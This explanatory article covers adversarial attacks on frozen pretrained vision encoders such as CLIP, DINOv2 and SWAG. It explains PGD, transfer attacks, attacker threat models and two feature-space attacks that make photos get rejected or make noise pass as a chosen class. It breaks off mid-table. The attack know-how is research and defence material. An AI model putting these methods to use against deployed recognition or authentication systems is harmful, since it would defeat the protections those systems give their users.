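# Minimal-knowledge attacks on large pretrained vision models and what they contribute to robustness

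## Pretrained vision models and adversarial examples

A pretrained vision model, or vision foundation model, is a large neural network that its developer trains once on a broad collection of images and other people reuse for their own tasks. OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 are well-known examples. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. Adversarial examples matter for pretrained models because many image systems now run on the same few models, and anyone can download those models' weights (the numbers a network learns in training).

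### Encoders, features and heads

People reuse the model's encoder, a function that takes an image and returns a fixed-length list of numbers called the image's features, or its embedding. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) studied 18 public encoders in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, with embeddings ranging from 384 numbers for the smallest encoder to 1,536 for the largest. A single number need not mean anything, but the position of the whole embedding relative to others matters. Two photographs of trains should have embeddings that are close together, and a photograph of a cat should have one elsewhere.

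A head is the small component that turns features into an answer for one task, such as a class name. If f is the encoder and g is the head, the system computes g(f(x)) for an image x.

The usual measure of closeness between two feature lists u and v is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers as arrows in space. To calculate it, the products of the lists' matching entries are added up and divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is 1, because only direction matters.

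### How CLIP, DINOv2 and SWAG learn

To train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, about a billion combinations. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of all the others, which places images and texts in one shared feature space. The team had first tried to predict the exact wording of each caption. Predicting an unordered bag of words was three times faster to learn, and matching whole captions to images was a further four times faster.

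Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained the image encoder in *DINOv2* without text. They assembled 142 million images by searching 1.2 billion pictures from the web for ones that resembled those in curated collections. They then trained a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher". The two networks receive different crops of the same picture, and each outputs a probability distribution over a large set of unnamed categories. The student's loss is −Σ pₜ log pₛ, where pₜ is the teacher's distribution and pₛ the student's; the loss is large when the two disagree. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. The training code also hides some patches of the picture from the student, which must still match the teacher's output for them. The encoder thus learns to represent two crops of a dog similarly.

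SWAG, also from Meta, falls between the other two models. In *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) trained it on 3.6 billion public Instagram images to predict their hashtags from a vocabulary of about 27,000. Researchers call such labels weak because they are easy to collect but unreliable. Some hashtags, such as #repost, don't describe the picture, and people leave most of what a picture contains untagged.

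### Three ways to use a frozen encoder

A user who leaves the encoder's weights untouched has a frozen encoder, and there are three common ways to get answers out of one.

Zero-shot classification needs no labelled images. The user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" and passes the sentences through CLIP's text encoder. The image goes through the image encoder, and CLIP predicts the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the image. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. This matches the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. Radford and colleagues also found that zero-shot CLIP performed poorly on specialised images, including satellite images, tumour slides and traffic signs. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so it cannot classify images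 this way as released.

With a linear head, the user computes the features of labelled images for the task and fits one weight for each feature and class. Only these weights change. The k-nearest-neighbour method (kNN) stores the features of the labelled images instead of fitting weights, and gives a new image the most common label among the k stored images whose features are closest to its own.

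Oquab and colleagues ran the last two methods on frozen versions of all three models. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet validation images that each model classified correctly.

| Model (largest version tested) | Training images | Training signal | Nearest neighbours | Linear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 400 million | Captions | 80.5 | 85.3 |
| SWAG ViT-H/14 | 3.6 billion | Hashtags | 82.6 | 85.7 |
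| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 142 million | Images alone | 83.5 | 86.5 |

Retraining the whole DINOv2 encoder on ImageNet (fine-tuning) raised its accuracy only from 86.5% to 88.5%, and the team concluded that "finetuning is optional". Many users skip it. *DINO-WAM* (2026) builds a robot controller on a frozen DINOv2 encoder and CLIP's text encoder. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) fits linear heads to 24 frozen encoders for a security task, telling real faces from faked ones. *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) segments medical scans with features from DINOv2's successor.

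### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a classifier labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the classifier output a different label of their choosing. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and image they tried. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled every altered image an ostrich.

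Such changes fool a classifier far more effectively than random noise does. When the team added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% right. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although their distortion was about sixteen times smaller.

Most later work sets a limit on the size of the change and then looks for the most harmful change within it. Digital images usually store each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most that any one of these values may change. With a budget of 16/255, an attacker may change a value of 120 to any value from 104 to 136. A value of 250 may fall to 234 but can rise only to 255. The budget applies to every value separately, so an attacker may change all of them, each by up to 16. Mathematicians call this limit an ℓ∞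 or max-norm constraint. Budgets of 16/255, about 6% of the full range, and 8/255 are both common.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simple explanation for why small changes to an image can fool a model. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If each value moves up or down by 16/255 at random, the effects mostly cancel and the total typically shifts by about 0.24, but if each value moves in the direction of its weight's sign, the effects all add up and the total shifts by about 94. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. In support, they showed that an attack based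 on the linear approximation worked on a wide variety of networks.

### Projected gradient descent

That attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. Its repeated version, projected gradient descent (PGD), is the engine inside many later attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the rule, which in slightly fuller notation is:

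$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

x is the original image, xᵗ is the altered image after t steps, y is the correct label, and θ is the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model is wrong. α is the step size, and S is the set of changes within the budget. One round goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up a little.
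2. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value by α in that direction.
3. Clip. The symbol Π stands for this projection: any value that has left the budget returns to the nearest allowed one.
4. Start again from the new image.

With a budget of 16/255 and a step of 4/255, a pixel value of 120 whose gradient stays positive goes to 124, 128, 132 and 136. A fifth step would take it to 140, and clipping puts it back at 136. If the sign turns negative, the value moves down again. (The method is "descent" only in name: the attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.)

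An attacker can define the loss without a label, as the cosine similarity between the encoder's features for the altered image and those for the original. The attacker then lowers this similarity by gradient descent until the two sets of features are very different. Attacks on pretrained encoders depend heavily on using this loss in place of one based on labels.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change within the budget. To test how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images from two small datasets. The final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better.

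The same procedure serves as a defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write this as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part finds the most harmful change δ within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that even this change does little damage on average. In an early trial on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%, so the model has to be trained on the harmful changes themselves. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified only 46% of images correctly under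 their strongest attack.

### Attacks with and without the model's weights

Step 1 of PGD requires the model's weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has them and black-box otherwise. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, describes the two main ways to attack without the weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD or a similar method on a surrogate, a model that the attacker can fully inspect, and then tries the altered image on the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target and uses its answers to improve the next attempt. Some attacks combine the two. Either kind may be untargeted, where any wrong answer will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular wrong answer.

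Early work showed that adversarial examples made for one model can transfer to another. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial images of digits for one small network, and a second network with a different number of units misclassified 20.3% of them. Stronger random noise caused the second network no errors. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), which first appeared in 2013, describes an attacker who trains a surrogate classifier to stand in for an unknown one. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained substitutes from just 800 queries each and used them to fool classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

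### One encoder under many systems

Attacks on a frozen encoder with a small head on top also date back to at least 2013. One of the networks Szegedy and colleagues attacked that year had about a billion parameters and had learned from YouTube images without labels. They put a car classifier on its features, kept the network frozen, and found slight changes to images that made the classifier miss the cars.

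More vision systems now share an encoder than in 2013, when the owner of a classifier had typically trained it for one job and an outsider could only guess at its design and data. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, point out that few organisations can afford to train a model like CLIP, and that those few publish their models on central sites such as Hugging Face. On 9 June 2023, a handful of the site's ten most popular zero-shot image classifiers had far more downloads than the rest. An attacker can therefore guess which encoder a target uses. If the guess is right, the attacker has the exact weights of everything except the head, which makes a seemingly black-box problem nearly white-box.

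Downloads are indirect evidence, since they do not show how many copies ended up in working products or how many users fine-tuned the weights first. Still, the concentration has continued even as the particular models have changed. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared encoders as the image-reading part of chatbots, and the nine best combinations all used a version of SigLIP 2, a public encoder trained on images and text in a similar way to CLIP.

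Sharing an encoder also changes the attacker's target. Most earlier attacks raised the loss on a known label, but a bare encoder has no labels, and an outsider may not know what task the head performs. The attacker can instead target the encoder's features, which every head on it depends on. Robustness to ordinary image changes gives little protection against adversarial ones. Pulfer and colleagues trained one head for classification and one for segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object) on a frozen DINOv2 encoder. Both heads coped well with blurring, flipping and JPEG compression but failed under adversarial changes.

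## What the attacker knows and does not know

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. "White-box" and "black-box" are shorthand for two such sets, and neither fits a pretrained encoder well. Someone who downloads DINOv2 has all of its weights but may not know whether the system built on it is used to analyze medical scans or check passports.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data. Most attacks on pretrained encoders are gray-box, so it is more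 useful to consider each piece of knowledge separately.

### The pieces of knowledge

An attacker who has the target's weights can compute gradients directly. One who knows only the architecture can pick a surrogate of the same kind, and one who has the training data can train a surrogate from scratch. Public pretrained models can partly replace the training data. Anyone who computes an attack on CLIP benefits from the images that shaped its weights, even without having those images. Suya and colleagues therefore count an attacker who uses only a downloaded model as having no data, but rate the attacker's position by the data the model was trained on.

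The attacker may also know something about how the owner uses the model: the downstream task, its class names, or some example images. Most older attacks need at least the class labels, so they do not carry over directly to a bare encoder, as *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) points out. Class names matter most to an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer. If the surrogate is CLIP, a single name is enough, because its text encoder turns the name into features the attacker can target.

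Finally, the attacker may be able to send the target queries and read its answers. A face-matching tool might return only "match" or "no match", while other services return confidence scores for a few classes or for all of them. Some systems return nothing useful, so an outsider may not learn whether the system reacted, when, or why. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, call these systems "invisible" and give Facebook's spam filter as an example.

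### Four dimensions of black-box attacks

Suya and colleagues sorted the 164 attacks in their survey along four dimensions:

- whether the attacker may query the target before the final attempt
- what the target returns: a label, the scores of the top few classes, or the scores of all classes
- how far the attacker's own data overlap with the target's training data: not at all, partly or completely
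- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model

These choices give 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. In eight of those 12, the attacker has plenty of images that differ at least partly from the target's training data. The team considers this perhaps the most realistic position, since anyone can collect large numbers of roughly similar images from the internet, but few outsiders can sample from a company's private dataset. They also found only one attack designed for a target that returns the scores of the top few classes, as many commercial services do. Clarifai, an image-recognition company, returns scores for at most 200 classes.

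How much of the model's output the attacker sees makes a large difference to success. In the team's targeted tests, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best attack using every score almost always succeeded, while the best attack using only the label succeeded 20% of the time. But more information does not always help. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong attack to use only the top class's score. It beat the existing attack for that setting but mostly lost to one that uses only the label.

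### Comparisons between unequal attackers

Researchers often compare their new attacks with older ones that assume less knowledge. The original evaluation of ODS-RGF, for example, compared it with the Square Attack. ODS-RGF used four surrogate models to guide its queries and needed 1,242 queries per image on average, while the Square Attack needed 2,317 without any surrogates. Suya and colleagues repeated the comparison but gave the Square Attack the same four models. They first tried to transfer adversarial images from the surrogates, then ran the Square Attack only on the images that failed to transfer. This simple combination needed 117 queries on average and succeeded on every image, whereas ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%.

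So the newer method's apparent advantage came from the surrogates. The same problem can arise with attacks on pretrained encoders, where a high success rate means little unless we know whether the attacker had the target's exact encoder, a smaller model from the same family, or an unrelated one.

### Attackers without a pretrained model

In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) consider an attacker who has no access to the target's weights or training data, cannot use models pretrained on such data and may not send queries. The attacker has only a handful of images, usually no more than 20 from two classes. Researchers call this a no-box attack. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines it formally and explains that the images must be few because an attacker with as many as the target's owner could simply train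 a similar model.

An ordinary classifier trained on 20 images memorises them and learns little that carries over to other models. Li and colleagues instead used an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and then redraws it. They trained it on images from two classes to redraw every image of a class as one fixed picture from that class, which requires telling the classes apart. The attack then alters an image so that the network's output moves away from the picture for the correct class and towards the picture for the other. The attacker trains a separate network for each image, using computing time to make up for missing knowledge.

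With ten face images per attack, the method reduced the accuracy of Clarifai's celebrity recognition from 100% to 15.4%. Li and colleagues allowed larger changes than most later studies do, up to a tenth of the full pixel range (about 26/255) for faces.

### Four threat models compared

Two groups studied attackers who start from a public pretrained model but made nearly opposite assumptions about the target. Inkawhich and colleagues assume that the owner leaves the encoder frozen and that the attacker may not know which encoder it is. Their attacker needs no class names to make an image unrecognisable to the target, and only one class name to make random noise pass as a member of that class. Ban and Dong (2022), who introduced pre-trained adversarial perturbations, assume that the attacker knows exactly which model the owner downloaded but that the owner then fine-tunes it. Their attacker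 also has a fairly large set of images from the model's pretraining data.

In *PUBDEF*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) define an attacker by what ordinary security measures fail to stop. An owner can keep the weights secret, return only labels, limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious patterns. These measures obstruct white-box and query attacks, but someone can still compute an adversarial image on a public model and submit it. Their attacker has full access to every public model trained for the same task as the target, but cannot train or fine-tune a model, does not have the target's training data and cannot refine an attack through repeated queries. Sitawarin and colleagues have in mind tasks such as authentication, where a failed attempt exposes the attacker at once.

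A closed commercial service is harder to define because its developer reveals little. Apruzzese and colleagues describe closed systems as those where users cannot inspect the code or components, and where owners may charge a fee or limit the number of queries. Other software in the service may resize or filter an image before the model receives it, and may change the model's output.

| | Inkawhich and colleagues | Ban and Dong | Sitawarin and colleagues | Closed commercial service |
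|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner runs | A public encoder, unchanged, with a head | A public model, fine-tuned | A private model for a task that public models also perform | A private system with unknown components |
| Target's weights | Guessed | Known as they were before fine-tuning | Unknown | Unknown |
| Training data | Unknown | A subset of the pretraining data | Unknown | Unknown |
| Task and classes | Unknown, or one class name | Unknown | Known | Partly visible in the answers |
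| Queries | None | None | Submissions, but no repeated probing | Allowed, often with fees or limits |

These attackers cannot be ranked on a single scale of knowledge. The attacker in Sitawarin et al. knows the task, unlike the one in Inkawhich et al., but is less likely to have the target's weights. The Sitawarin et al. attacker also has public models, which the no-box attacker in Li et al. lacks, but, unlike that attacker, cannot train any.

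### Guessing the encoder

*Adversarial Example Games* (2020) formalizes partial knowledge. The attacker knows only that the target belongs to some set of models, F. The attacker knows the target exactly if F contains a single model, but knows almost nothing about it if F contains every network with a certain broad design.

In these terms, Inkawhich and colleagues argue that F is small, so an attacker can pick the most popular encoder, run PGD on it and largely ignore the unknown head.

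An attack does more damage when the attacker correctly guesses the target model. One test used OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 to attack zero-shot classifiers of cat and dog breeds. Accuracy fell to 7.0% when the target was that same model but averaged 57.6% across the other CLIP models in the pool. In another test, an attacker with the exact target model often needed only about half the budget to do the same damage as one without it.

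The attacker can also attack several surrogate models at once. Inkawhich and colleagues did this and tested the images on DINOv2 and SWAG encoders that were not among the surrogates. The table shows the percentage of altered pet photographs that the targets still classified correctly with a linear head, at a budget of 16/255. Where the surrogate and the target come from the same family, the surrogate is a smaller version.

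| Surrogates | DINOv2 target | SWAG target |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 70.3 | 10.6 |
| Two CLIP models | 38.1 | 11.0 |
| DINOv2 | 3.2 | 14.7 |
| Two CLIP models and SWAG | 30.6 | 4.8 |
| Two CLIP models and DINOv2 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

A wrong guess can make the attack much weaker. Images made on SWAG left the DINOv2 target with 70.3% accuracy. But images made on CLIP and DINOv2 together reduced both targets to below 5%, even though the combination contained no SWAG model. An attacker who chooses a varied set of popular encoders may therefore not have to guess correctly. These results come from one dataset and a fairly large budget, and the targets and surrogates were all vision transformers.

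The argument that an attacker can guess the encoder relies on download counts from June 2023. Those counts predate SigLIP 2, so they don't indicate which encoder a system uses in 2026. An attacker would need current counts, which Hugging Face displays on its model pages, but even these leave out private copies and models that a company serves only through its own products.

Fine-tuning is a more serious obstacle because it changes the weights that the attacker copied, though how serious depends on the method. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) describes how the cost of retraining very large models has led developers to freeze the original weights and train small added modules instead. In that case, the attacker still has an exact copy of most of the network. Some attackers also plan for fine-tuning. In the threat model of *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), the attacker downloads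 a public encoder, knows nothing about the task, and must still produce images that work after fine-tuning and against common defences. The images must also make the target give one answer chosen by the attacker, which earlier attacks of this kind did not try to do.

If the encoder is private, the guess fails, and the attacker can only transfer an attack from a different model or query the target. But owners do not always protect their private models. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 41% of the mobile apps that used machine learning left their models unprotected, so anyone who installs one of these apps may be able to extract the weights.

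### The debate over realistic attackers

Many security practitioners doubt that anyone outside a laboratory attacks models this way. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include staff from Meta and Norton, argue that real attackers use simple tricks because those take few resources and still work. They reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or on defences against them, at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% dealt with computer vision and 80% used standard benchmarks in their experiments.

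In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese reports that the team searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI systems, and found no case involving adversarial examples. The team then examined web pages that had confused a commercial phishing detector. Vassilev and colleagues report that 100 of the 4,600 uncertain cases were adversarial, and that the attackers had used methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. Attacks on face recognition show a similar pattern. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and other people's photographs. Prosecutors later said that a man had worn wigs to verify fake driving licences in a $2.5 million fraud.

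However, the phishing study could easily have missed the most successful attacks, because its sample contained only pages about which the detector was unsure. A well-made adversarial image leads a model to a confident wrong answer, so it would not have been in the sample.

Evidence from other fields is also a weak guide to images. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises the same objection for systems that detect network intrusions. An outsider cannot see such a system's gradients or query it, and cannot freely change measurements of network traffic because they depend on one another. But an attacker can change pixels independently, and many image encoders are public.

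Sitawarin and colleagues accept much of the objection. They agree that the white-box attacker of most academic work is unrealistic, so theirs cannot train models or send long series of queries. They reply that transfer attacks from public models still take little effort, since the attacker only has to download a model, run a known algorithm and submit the result. In the worst case, this reduced the accuracy of an undefended ImageNet classifier from 80.4% to zero. That result used the best combination of 24 public models and 11 algorithms, and an attacker who cannot query the target would not know which combination to choose.

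*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the ones that work. This assumes that the attacker would choose this approach and can measure whether a change helped.

Neither reply shows that anyone has carried out such an attack for gain. The effort a transfer attack takes also matters less than how it compares with the effort of simpler tricks. A fraudster who can get past a filter by blurring a logo has no reason to learn PGD. That could change as encoders improve, because attackers will have more reason to compute gradients if simple tricks stop working. The DINOv2 heads that Pulfer and colleagues tested were already fairly robust to blurring.

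In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned the objection into a calculation. They compare a normal model of accuracy A with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by z. A share p of all inputs is adversarial. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attacker costs cₐ. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model makes errors on attacked inputs only at its ordinary rate. If training costs nothing extra, the two models are equally good when:

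$$c_a\,p\,(A - z) = c_n\,(1 - p)\,z$$

The left side is the saving from attacks that the robust model withstands, and the right side is the cost of its additional errors on normal inputs. If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = Ap. For a model that is 95% accurate and receives 1% adversarial inputs, the robust version pays off only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models, but make an exception where attacks are frequent or unusually expensive, as in fraud.

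The ImageNet accuracies that Sitawarin and colleagues report show how much those two conditions matter. The adversarially trained model has a normal accuracy of 63.0%, 17.4 points below the undefended one. If a successful attack did as much harm as an ordinary error, the adversarially trained model would be the better choice only if at least about 22% of all images were adversarial. If a successful attack did 100 times as much harm, about one image in 360 would be enough.

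The threshold also depends on the threat model. PubDef, the team's own defence, targets only transfer attacks from public models and lowers normal accuracy by just 1.8 points. By the same formula, with errors on normal and adversarial images weighted equally, it would be worth using if about 2% of images were adversarial. Both defences stop fewer attacks than the formula assumes, so the real thresholds are higher.

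## Changing an image's features with little or no knowledge of the task

The two attacks by Inkawhich and colleagues target the system's out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, the component that decides whether an image belongs to the task. One makes the system fail to recognise photographs, and the other makes it mistake noise for a chosen object.

### Rejecting images outside the task

Suppose a company uses CLIP to sort photographs into aeroplanes, trains, dogs and cats. These four are the task's in-distribution (ID) classes, and an image of anything else is out-of-distribution (OOD). A zero-shot classifier always picks one of the four names, even for a photograph of a tree. That photograph is OOD even though CLIP saw plenty of trees in training, because ID and OOD depend only on the task's list of classes.

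An OOD detector gives each image a score and rejects it as "none of these" if the score is below a threshold. Inkawhich and colleagues expect that almost every system that puts a closed list of classes on a general encoder will need one. They did not check how many deployed systems have one, but their attacks also cause wrong answers in systems without one.

For zero-shot CLIP they used a detector called Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, defined as:

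$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}}(x) = \max_{i}\ \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

K is the number of classes, and sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the image and the sentence "this is a photo of a" followed by the name of class i. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences between the similarities affect the score. Ming and colleagues mostly set it to 1. The fraction turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1, and the score is the largest share.

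The table works this out for two invented images.

| Image | Dog | Cat | Train | Aeroplane | MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.265 |
| Photograph of a tree | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.254 |

Both images have a highest similarity of 0.26, so they can't be told apart by that number alone. But the dog's best match is clearly higher than its other three similarities, while the tree is about equally similar to everything. An image with four equal similarities would score exactly 0.25, so a score threshold of 0.26 accepts the dog and rejects the tree. Ming and colleagues observed that in CLIP, OOD images, like the tree, tend to have nearly the same similarity to every class name. They set the threshold so that 95% of ID images pass. In one test with 100 classes, it was about 0.011, just above the lowest possible score of 0.01.

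The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and one that guesses at random has 50%. Below 50%, the detector tends to score OOD images higher than ID images. MCM averaged 99.6% when the task was Oxford Pets, a set of photographs of cat and dog breeds, and 90.8% when it was all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For systems with a linear head or a nearest-neighbour classifier, Inkawhich and colleagues used the head's highest class probability as the score.

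### An attack that needs no class names

The attack on ordinary photographs, Away From Start, looks for the change δ that makes the image's features least like the original ones:

$$\min_{\delta \in S}\ \cos\left(f(x+\delta),\ f(x)\right)$$

Here f is the surrogate's image encoder, x is the original photograph and S is the set of changes within the budget. The formula contains no class names and works for any image encoder, including those without an accompanying text encoder.

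The similarity starts at 1, its maximum, where the gradient is zero, so the attacker first has to change the image slightly. The attacker then lowers the similarity with the same kind of repeated steps as in PGD. The features of each ID class occupy a limited region of the feature space, so features that move far from where they started will probably leave the region of the correct class and may end up outside every region.

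The system then rejects an image of a real dog as outside its known classes. Inkawhich and colleagues call this a silent false negative. The harm depends on what the system does with rejected images. If it ignores them, it can miss an object entirely. If it sends them to a person for review, the attack mainly adds to that person's work. At a gate that opens only for recognised faces, an attacker whose image is rejected can't get in.

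### Results on eight CLIP models

The team used eight popular CLIP models from Hugging Face. Three came from OpenAI and five from LAION, a non-profit group that releases open versions of CLIP. Six are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, and two use a convolutional design called ConvNeXt. The four tasks were Oxford Pets, Food-101 (photographs of dishes), and sets of 20 and 100 ImageNet classes. The team altered every test image in 20 steps with a budget of 16/255, adding momentum and random resizing to help the changes transfer. They then tested the images on every CLIP model that had not served as a surrogate.

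The table shows average accuracy on these unseen models, in percent. The single surrogate is LAION's ViT-H/14, the most effective one on every task. The last column shows the share of altered images that MCM rejected when the attacker used all three surrogates, at a threshold that rejects 5% of the originals.

| Task | Original images (range over models) | One CLIP surrogate | Two CLIP surrogates | Two CLIP surrogates and DINOv2 | Rejected |
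|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 85.9–94.1 | 16.4 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 96.8 |
| Food-101 | 80.1–92.3 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 97.4 |
| ImageNet-20 | 90.1–93.0 | 39.8 | 25.8 | 20.5 | 91.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | 83.0–91.2 | 26.6 | 15.3 | 10.4 | 68.1 |

The single-surrogate figures average over seven targets and the others over six, because models used as surrogates are excluded from the targets. This difference barely affects the comparison. On the same six targets, the single surrogate leaves 15.1% accuracy on Oxford Pets, so adding a second CLIP model roughly halves the accuracy and adding DINOv2 halves it again. DINOv2's contribution is surprising, since every target is a CLIP model and DINOv2 was trained without any text.

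Results differed between architectures, which the averages don't show. When the two surrogates were CLIP transformers trained by LAION, the accuracy of OpenAI's three transformers on Oxford Pets fell to between 4.0% and 6.0%. The two ConvNeXt models kept 10.6% and 19.7%, although LAION had trained them too. Adding DINOv2 as a surrogate cut the larger ConvNeXt model's accuracy from 19.7% to 7.7%.

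Accuracy fell furthest on Oxford Pets and Food-101, where many classes look alike. A small shift in features is probably enough to change a prediction from one breed of terrier to another, while the 20 ImageNet classes are further apart. The study did not test this explanation.

Away From Start does not control whether the detector rejects an altered image or accepts it with a wrong label. On ImageNet-100, MCM still accepted 31.9% of the altered images. At most 10.4% of all the images got the right label, so at least 21.5% passed the detector with a wrong one. MCM is a weaker detector on this task even without an attack, but the same thing happened on Oxford Pets when the attacker had the target's exact weights. There, LAION's ViT-B/32 labelled only 1.0% of the altered images correctly, yet its detector accepted 30.7% of them. The attack pushes the features away from their starting point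 but not toward any particular point, and some land in another class's region.

To see how the features had changed, the team used CLIP-Interrogator, which searches for a text description that matches an image's features. It described one altered train as a "bunch of luggage" and a red salamander as a "painting of a cat". Most descriptions changed less. A hamburger was described as a sandwich, and the descriptions of several dishes gained words such as "fractals". A hamburger is arguably a sandwich, which makes it hard to set a detection threshold. A detector loose enough to accept this hamburger would also accept sandwiches unrelated to hamburgers.

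### DINOv2 and SWAG as targets

The pet photographs altered using two CLIP models reduced the accuracy of linear heads on DINOv2 and SWAG to 38.1% and 11.0%. The DINOv2 detector rejected 79.2% of the altered images as out-of-distribution, and the SWAG detector rejected 91.5%.

Swapping the linear head for a nearest-neighbour classifier barely changed the accuracies, which were 41.0% and 11.6%, but it did change how often the systems rejected altered images. The DINOv2 system now rejected only 47.8% of them and the SWAG system 76.7%. The score may be part of the reason, because a nearest-neighbour classifier's confidence is the share of neighbours that agree. If most of a displaced image's neighbours belong to the same wrong class, the system is confident in a wrong answer. So an attacker who specifically wants a rejection depends somewhat on the head, even though the formula doesn't use it.

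### Noise that passes for a chosen class

The other attack, Towards Target, starts from an image of random noise and needs the name of one class in the task. It uses CLIP's shared space for images and text:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \cos\left(F(x+\delta),\ T(y)\right) - \lambda\,\cos\left(F(x+\delta),\ F(x)\right)$$

F(x) is the noise image's position in the shared space, and T(y) is the position of a sentence such as "this is a photo of a beagle". The first term pulls the image towards the sentence. The second is Away From Start again, with a weight λ of 0.25. This term is optional, but Inkawhich and colleagues found in experiments that it helps the image fool other models.

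If the attack works, the system identifies pure noise as a beagle. Unlike Away From Start, the attack requires a surrogate with a text encoder but not a photograph of a beagle.

The team made 1,000 noise images per task, using 500 steps and two LAION models as surrogates. They tested the images on one of the surrogates and on OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which the attack had not used.

| Task and target | Labelled as the chosen class (%) | Accepted by MCM (%) | AUROC, real photographs against noise (%) |
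|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets, surrogate | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.2 |
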